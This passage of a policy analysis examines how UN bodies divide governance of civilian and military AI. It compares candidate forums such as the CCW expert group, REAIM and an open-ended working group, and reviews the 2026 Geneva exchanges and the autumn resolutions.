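| The company builds the model | May examine it | May not, while the model is civilian | May not |
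| The company tests its safety | May examine the tests, including for criminal misuse | May not, while the model is civilian | May not |
| The ministry buys it | May not | May examine the purchase | Only if it is for an autonomous weapon system |
| The ministry puts it in a targeting tool | May not | May examine the tool | Disputed if a human decides; may if the system attacks by itself |

The last entry is disputed because the expert group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI reports that some people read this as including software that informs targeting decisions. A system's classification can also depend on its operating mode. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which waits for an operator in manual mode but engages the selected target independently in automatic mode.

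Companies already market tools of this kind. Blanchard and Bruun cite Scale AI, an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing which munition to use to destroy a target. The company had reportedly trained the chatbot on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, and press reports said the underlying model came from Meta.

The main problem arises between the second step and the fourth. The company's tests may show that the model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but they reveal little about how often it would confuse a school with a barracks. Blanchard and Bruun point out that AI systems tend to fail at tasks they were not designed for. Someone would have to compare the test results with the model's performance in the targeting tool, but neither track assigns that job to any institution.

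Mandates are split between civilian and military AI, but information can still pass between the two. A diplomat can take the Panel's findings on language models into a meeting on military AI. Passing information the other way is harder, because the Panel is not allowed to assess what happened when an army used one of those models, even if the army published the results.

The Security Council could discuss all four steps, because the limits in the Assembly's resolutions don't apply to the Council's agenda. It has held three formal meetings on AI and international security since 2023. The latest, in September 2025, was an exchange of views that did not aim at a decision, so it did little to fill the gap between the two tracks.

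### The case for specialised forums

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that different risks need different experts. A diplomat who has spent ten years on autonomous weapons knows the law of armed conflict, which an official who works on AI in schools has no reason to learn. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) supports this argument. It examines particular military systems instead of "AI" as a whole, and finds that software for processing intelligence raises different problems from software that recommends targets.

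Blanchard and Bruun's analysis partly supports the same conclusion. If the CCW expert group took on decision-support systems, it would have to either consider only those closest to weapons or divide its time among systems for everything from logistics to forecasting. But they also warn that separate forums could produce inconsistent rules for the same machine, a real danger with a system like the Patriot.

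The case for a specialised forum is strongest for nuclear forces. Few states have the weapons, their systems are secret, and a general meeting on AI is unlikely to agree on precise limits on them. A specialised forum could also suit decision-support systems and procurement. In all three cases, this supports giving the subject a proper place on the military side, but it does not show that existing forums are adequate or give a reason to involve the Global Dialogue.

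The argument is much weaker against SIPRI's findings on civilian AI. It holds for some kinds of misuse, since members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties have begun to discuss with industry how AI could help people make such weapons. But other problems come from the technology and appear wherever people use it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists three that existing approaches to autonomous weapons were not designed for: decisions that are hard to interpret, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that declines after deployment. A hospital and an army could encounter all three in the same model, and it would be wasteful for separate forums to each study them from scratch.

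Boulanin and colleagues would keep the specialised forums and connect them. They suggest that the UN's disarmament office coordinate work under the chemical, biological, conventional and nuclear weapons treaties through a joint working group. The group could share what each forum learned about AI, but it would still need a source of evidence on how models perform in military use.

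## CIGI, legal scholars and other institutes: which forum should take up military AI

An expert network devoted to military AI could supply some of that evidence. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) proposed one in September 2025, a month after the General Assembly adopted the non-military limit. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the first REAIM summit in 2023, and the commission's main report is *Responsible by Design* (2025).

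The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, was one of eight organisations that supported or took part in the commission's work. In 2025, CIGI also published a policy brief on how people in armed forces work with AI systems, written by Ingvild Bode, who sat on the commission's expert advisory group. The commission cites the brief when it asks whether users understand AI outputs well enough to justify decisions based on them. The chair and 17 commissioners take sole responsibility for the commission's proposals, so these links do not commit CIGI to them.

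Afina and Persi Paoli of UNIDIR and Boulanin of SIPRI also advised the commission, so any agreement between it and those institutes is not independent confirmation.

### A permanent dialogue and an expert network

Two of the commission's five core recommendations concern institutions. One is a permanent dialogue on military AI among governments, armed forces, companies and civil society. It would start from a yearly REAIM meeting and could later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN. The other is the expert network, run from a central hub, which would maintain trusted collections of material, watch for new problems and help states with less expertise.

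The network would work closely with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so that lessons from high-stakes military uses could inform general AI governance. Information could then pass between the military and civilian tracks without any change to the limit. The commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, presents the recommendations as complementing both resolution 79/239 on military AI and resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue.

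The Panel could make only limited use of what it received, because it still could not assess how an army used a model. The commission also designed the network to spread knowledge and build capacity, not to issue an agreed scientific assessment, so the network would not be a military counterpart of the Panel.

In a third recommendation, the commission calls on states to agree "at a legally binding level" that humans must authorise any use of nuclear weapons. But its explanation also accepts national policy declarations instead of an international agreement, and these would not normally be legally binding.

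### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges of June 2026 were the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. Resolution 80/58, which UNODA quotes on its page for the meeting, opened the exchanges to all member and observer states, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry. Governments from every region attended, but the United States did not. Israel and most of the sector's big technology companies did not take an active part either, according to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*.

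Some of the most relevant experience was therefore missing. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) gives an example of the technology at issue, the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026.

The thirteen sessions covered topics including the definition of military AI, nuclear forces, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, and the gap in capacity between countries. Participants had one hour to discuss proposals for rules, which included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia opposed all binding measures.

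Accounts of the outcome differ in emphasis. Vestner and Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, report that most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many favoured an open-ended working group. Joris and colleagues saw no consensus on the next step beyond a general wish to keep talking. Both accounts can be right, since most states can favour a process without all of them agreeing to it. Whether majority support is enough depends on how a forum makes decisions.

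### The human rights case against a military exception

Joris of ARTICLE 19 and Siatitsa and Falchetta of Privacy International argue that military AI shares so many models and suppliers with civilian AI that treating it as a separate subject is becoming hard to justify. States have already accepted principles of transparency, accountability and oversight for AI in general. The three lawyers say talks on military AI should begin with those principles and add special rules only where military conditions require them.

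Their argument is clearest for data. A government might record the faces and fingerprints of a whole population, and its army might later use the register to draw up a list of targets. Under the law of armed conflict, the main questions are whether the people on the list are lawful targets and whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Human rights law raises the earlier questions of whether the government had a legal basis for collecting the data and whether the collection was necessary and proportionate. Joris and colleagues observed that the official sessions in June largely treated such data as a neutral technical input.

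They make a similar point about companies, which supply the cloud services, models and maintenance on which military systems depend. Under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies already have a responsibility to look for and prevent harm in their operations. The official sessions dealt almost entirely with states.

The argument is weak where Joris and colleagues say that the existing foundations of AI governance "remain applicable" to military AI, because states wrote military exceptions into several of them. Resolution 78/265 and the Global Digital Compact concern only the non-military domain. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. These texts can serve only as models for military rules. The argument therefore rests on human rights law itself, which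 has no general exception for armies.

Some governments dispute even that. India (2025) voted for resolution 80/58 in the First Committee but abstained on two of its paragraphs. It said that it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict, and that applying human rights law is not the committee's business. If other delegations took the second view, few UN forums would be left to discuss military AI and human rights together, since the Global Dialogue does not cover military uses. The Human Rights Council has had a study made of the subject, but that does not give governments a regular forum for discussing it.

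Joris and colleagues want human rights bodies and experts on digital rights to take part in whatever official process on military AI comes next, but they do not ask the Assembly to lift the limit on the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's objection about dual-use systems concerns the limit more directly. States could address much of that objection while still excluding military AI, by stating that the limit covers only military purposes.

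### The case for keeping the limit

The negotiators said little publicly about why they set the limit, so the case for it is largely inferred. States may have accepted it to secure consensus. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, but a few months later Russia and the United States both voted against resolution 80/58, on military AI. A Panel with a mandate to examine military AI might have met the same opposition.

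If that was the bargain, it has only partly worked. The limit may help keep Russia in the civilian track, but it has not kept the United States there. In November 2026, even a draft on purely non-military AI divided the Second Committee.

Vestner and Cleobury say that states with strong armed forces and advanced AI are cautious about new law, or opposed to it, because it might restrict their own use of the technology. One could argue from this, though Vestner and Cleobury do not, that these states would also obstruct a Panel that studied military AI. They might contest its appointments, for example, or withhold evidence. However, the Panel cannot tell governments what to do, so a report on how often targeting software makes mistakes would not restrict any army. It could still embarrass one, and governments have resisted scrutiny for lesser reasons.

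The disarmament forums also have the specialists. Most of the invited speakers in June were experts in the law of armed conflict, which Joris and colleagues see as one reason why human rights received so little attention. A defender of the limit could argue instead that targeting law should be left to the people who know it. That is a good reason to keep talks on weapons out of the Dialogue, but not to restrict the Panel, since the Secretary-General could recommend specialists in military AI if the Panel's terms allowed.

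### Five possible forums

The limit matters less if states can build an adequate forum for military AI. The table compares the candidate forums with the option of extending the civilian bodies' scope to military AI.

| Forum | Who supports it | How it decides | Who belongs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue and Panel, without the limit | Critics of the limit supply arguments, but Joris and colleagues do not propose it | The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary; the Panel reports evidence | All states and other groups in the Dialogue; 40 experts on the Panel | No power to make rules, and a risk of losing support for the civilian work |
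| Open-ended working group | Vestner and Cleobury; many states in June | States would have to choose between majority and consensus | Every UN member that wishes to join | The United States would probably stay away |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Russia | Consensus | Every UN member | One state can block it, and one did in 2026 |
| CCW expert group | Many major military powers, for autonomous weapons | Consensus | 128 states with a say; others may attend | Covers one class of weapon |
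| REAIM | The Netherlands, South Korea and their partners; the Global Commission, as a starting point | Each state chooses whether to endorse a text | Invited states, companies and researchers | Russia has no invitation, and the texts do not bind |

Vestner and Cleobury propose a working group to examine particular aspects of armed forces' use of AI and make recommendations. Several states in Geneva suggested confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Vestner and Cleobury concede that diplomats are tired of such groups after recent ones on biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space, and that small delegations can hardly keep up with them all.

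They also think the present American administration would almost certainly not take part. The United States regards UN decisions about the future of AI as violating national sovereignty. In their view the group would still be universal, because any state could join when it chose. That is a fair definition of an open forum, but a forum without the United States would not help a government learn how American forces test their targeting software.

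Russia brought a working paper to Geneva and did not object to a dialogue on military AI, provided that the dialogue was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. As long as the United States stays away, nobody can meet the last condition, so Russia has a reason to reject whatever the others set up.

Russia proposed to hold the dialogue in the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that discusses disarmament and makes recommendations. Every state belongs to the commission and it has experience of drafting principles, so the choice is sensible on paper. But earlier in 2026 the United States had brought its formal work to a halt by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Vestner and Cleobury call the Russian proposal perhaps "mischievous". It would give Russia a veto in the stalled commission.

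China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supported a new UN process. It also accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China publicly favours a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, although Vestner and Cleobury expect it to be wary of anything that would soon limit its advantages. A working group would test that position more than a general statement in Geneva did.

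The hardest choice for a working group's sponsors is the decision rule. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that requiring consensus might make the United States and Russia more willing to engage, because either could block an outcome it disliked. The group would then have the same weakness as the Disarmament Commission and the CCW. With majority voting, it could adopt recommendations without US or Russian support, but neither country would have much reason to follow them.

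Consensus sometimes produces results. In autumn 2025 the United States joined the consensus on a resolution about the UN's open-ended working group on cyber security, while warning against new costs, according to its *Explanation of vote*. So it does not object to working groups as such. The precedent is encouraging for voluntary measures, such as notifying others of accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects for binding limits on weapons.

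REAIM avoids the problem by letting each state decide for itself. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the 2023 summit's call to action and 63 endorsed the 2024 blueprint. The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Kenya announced in June that it would host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. REAIM includes companies, which were mostly missing from the June exchanges, and the United States has not rejected it as firmly as it has a UN role. Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, calls REAIM "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions. REAIM cannot replace a UN process because a major power will not accept it, but other states may still be able to meet American officials and suppliers there.

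### What states chose in autumn 2026

The First Committee met in October, before the CCW conference that would decide the future of the expert group on autonomous weapons. States therefore had to either start a process on military AI without knowing how much it would overlap with the group's work, or wait and lose momentum.

On 30 October the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea, with 171 states in favour, according to the South Korean foreign ministry (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The text takes a cautious step by providing for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. Support for discussion has clearly not faded, although this committee vote, which precedes a decision by the full Assembly, is not strictly comparable with the 167 votes that resolution 80/58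 won in the Assembly the year before.

The term "structured dialogue" suggests something more organised than the June exchanges, but it does not specify whether states may negotiate, how long they will meet or whether one state can block an outcome. It is too early to treat it as the working group that Vestner and Cleobury had in mind. If states only exchange views, the dialogue would give military AI roughly what the Global Dialogue offers civilian AI.

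The CCW conference ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating rules failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the text left open whether future measures would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

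The CCW's consensus rule largely explains this result. It kept the main military powers in the talks, and they used it to avoid a commitment. That autumn, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The outcome makes the expert group less likely to take up the rest of military AI, since it now has two more years of work on a subject that has already divided it. States that were waiting to learn the group's fate no longer have that reason to delay, and can give the structured dialogue the matters the group leaves aside, including most decision-support systems, procurement and the data behind military models. They would have to define the boundary between the two forums' work carefully, because systems such as the Patriot can fall on either side of it.
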